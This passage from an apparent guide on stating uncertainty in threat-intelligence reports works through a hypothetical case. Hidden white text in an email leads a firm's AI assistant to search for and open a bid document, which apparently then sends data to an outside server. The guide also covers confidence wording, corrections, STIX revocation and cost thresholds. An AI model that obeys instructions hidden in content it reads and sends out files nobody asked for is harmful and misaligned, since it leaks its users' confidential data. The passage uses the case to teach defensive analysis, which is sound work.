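| Somebody tried to manipulate the assistant | **Observed:** white text in the email told the assistant to find bid documents and send them to a web address. The firm had not ordered a test | Almost certain (95–99%) | High |
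| The assistant followed the hidden text | **Observed:** it searched for "bid" two seconds after reading the email, and opened one file. **Inferred:** the email caused the search, because no employee had asked for it | Almost certain (95–99%) | High |
| Part of a bid document left the firm | **Observed:** the assistant sent about 4 kB to the address in the email. **Inferred:** this included text from the file | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate |
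| The leak cost the firm the contract | **Observed:** bidding closed on 6 June, and the logs from 1 to 6 June show no similar request. **Assumed:** nothing leaked before 1 June, when the logs begin | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Low |
| The attackers were Chinese hackers | **Observed:** the web address led to a rented server in Hong Kong | No judgement | None |
| Attacks are surging and have hit 12% of companies | **Observed:** in a survey by a software seller, six of 50 customers had seen a suspicious prompt | No judgement | None |

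The judgement about the document depends on the size of the request. The assistant's normal requests are under 1 kB, while the first page of the file is about 4 kB. Encryption hid the contents, so the request might have contained something else, such as the employee's other emails. The 80–95% is the overall probability that part of the document was sent out, so readers shouldn't multiply it by the probability that the assistant followed the text, as they must with the conditional probabilities in the section on attribution.

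ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, so leaving out a judgement about the attacker needs some defence. The defence is that anyone can rent a server in Hong Kong, and the analysts don't know who usually sends such emails. Any percentage would be a guess about hackers in general and would have little to do with this case. *Estimative Language*, a practitioner's manual, suggests recording such a question as a gap and assigning somebody to fill it. Here, that person could ask the hosting company who paid for the server.

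The rewritten report might have the headline "Hidden text in an email made a firm's AI assistant open a bid document", followed by this text:

> On 9 June, an engineering firm received an email containing hidden instructions for its AI assistant. The assistant read the email, searched for bid documents two seconds later and opened one, though no employee had asked it to. It is almost certain (95–99%) that the hidden text caused the search. Our confidence is high because we examined the email and the assistant's complete log for that day. The assistant then sent about 4 kB of data to an outside server. It is very likely (80–95%) that this included part of the bid document. Our confidence is moderate because the contents were encrypted and we are relying on the size of the request. The firm later lost the contract. It is very unlikely (5–20%) that a leak through the assistant was the reason,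 since bidding had closed three days before the email arrived. Our confidence is low because the firm had deleted its logs from before 1 June, and we are assuming there was no earlier leak that could have helped a rival. We don't know who sent the email or how common such attacks are. We did not examine the outside server, the employee's laptop or any other company's records. The server's records could confirm or disprove the leak. A copy of the document in a rival's files, dated before 6 June, would change our view of why the firm lost the contract.

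The new version is much longer, but each addition helps readers. Another company can search its mail for white text, the firm knows which records to request next, and readers have no reason to blame China based on it.

### Percentages, headlines and summaries

The original paragraph claimed that 12% of companies had been hit, but didn't mention that this figure came from only 50 companies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 24%, and it doesn't account for all 50 having bought security software from the same seller. The survey question was also about who had seen a suspicious prompt, which is much less serious than being "hit".

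The claim that attacks were surging came from comparing two surveys. The number of customers who reported a suspicious prompt had doubled from three to six, but the seller had asked only 25 customers in the first year, so the share was 12% both times. An accurate sentence would be "Six of the 50 customers who answered had seen a suspicious prompt, compared with three of 25 a year earlier."

Caveats often disappear when somebody shortens a report. hack.lu's *Why does the CTI industry struggle with communicating uncertainties?* (2023), the summary of a conference talk, notes that even reputable companies have trouble stating uncertainty consistently within one report. Different people may write the analysis, the summary and the headline. ODNI and PHIA both sensibly want the main judgements near the beginning, but this means many readers will see nothing else.

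A headline has no room for a confidence statement, so it should use a claim that doesn't need one. In the rewritten report, that claim is that the assistant opened the document. The leak belongs in the summary, with "very likely (80–95%)" in the same sentence. The writers can test the wording by giving only the headline and summary to a colleague and asking what happened. If the colleague thinks a rival won the contract with stolen figures, the summary needs revising.

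### Correcting a published judgement

Suppose the hosting company produces its server's records on 2 July. They show that the assistant had sent a list of the employee's meetings, not the bid document. The security company could add this at the top of its report:

> On 2 July, we corrected our 16 June statement that part of a bid document had very likely (80–95%) left the firm. We now think there is almost no chance (1–5%) of this, because the server's records show that the assistant sent a list of meetings. We still think it almost certain that hidden text made the assistant open the document.

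ODNI asks for this kind of explanation when a judgement changes, and warns against standard phrases such as "in light of new information", which omit what the information was.

A correction like this doesn't mean the analysts did poor work. Even if they use "very likely" properly, between one in 20 and one in five of those claims will be false. If they had already had the server's records in June and misread them, that would have been a mistake. The note should make clear whether the analysts received new evidence or made a mistake, since only a mistake is a reason to doubt their other reports.

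The writers also have to reach people who have already acted on the report. They can send the note to everyone who received the original and to any news outlet that covered it. STIX has rules for correcting shared data. A new version of an object keeps the same identifier but has a later modification time, so programs can identify the current version. The creator can also permanently revoke an object, which would suit an indicator for the Hong Kong server if the hosting company had since reassigned its address to an unrelated customer.

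OASIS recommends creating a new object when a change would alter the existing object's meaning, and suggests that changing the country listed for a hacking group might qualify. Other records may refer to the existing object, and editing its description could make them false.

These rules don't guarantee that a correction arrives. Only an object's original creator can revoke it or issue a new version. If another company has edited the object and republished it, that copy has a different identifier and won't change when the original does. The company should have linked its copy to the original, but somebody still has to follow the link to find the correction. Some firewalls may also go on blocking the dentist, because OASIS leaves it to each program to decide what to do with revoked data.

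### Choosing what to do

A stated probability helps defenders choose between actions that cost different amounts. Defenders sometimes complain that caveats make a report useless, which is fair when the caveats are phrases such as "may have leaked" and "cannot be ruled out", because these don't help them decide whether to act.

If an action costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the claim is true, it is worth taking when the probability p satisfies:

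p × L > C, or p > C / L

The engineering firm could have applied this in June, when the report put the probability of a leak at 80–95%. The sums below are invented and assume that each action would prevent all of the loss listed beside it.

| Action | Cost | Loss it would prevent if the document leaked | Worth taking if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search other mailboxes for the same text | £200 | £10,000 | 2% |
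| Stop the assistant from contacting unknown websites | £3,000 | £30,000 | 10% |
| Warn the client whose details were in the document | £15,000 | £25,000 | 60% |
| Rewrite three other bids that use the same figures | £90,000 | £100,000 | 90% |

The firm should have taken the first three actions immediately, since even 80% is well above their thresholds. Rewriting the bids was a closer decision, because it would have cost £90,000 and saved an expected £80,000 at 80% or £95,000 at 95%.

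The moderate confidence level helps with that decision, as does the report's explanation that the server's records could settle the question. If the other bids weren't due until August, the firm could have asked for those records and waited. The original paragraph, which stated that hackers had stolen the documents, would have led the firm to spend £90,000 rewriting bids that nobody had seen.
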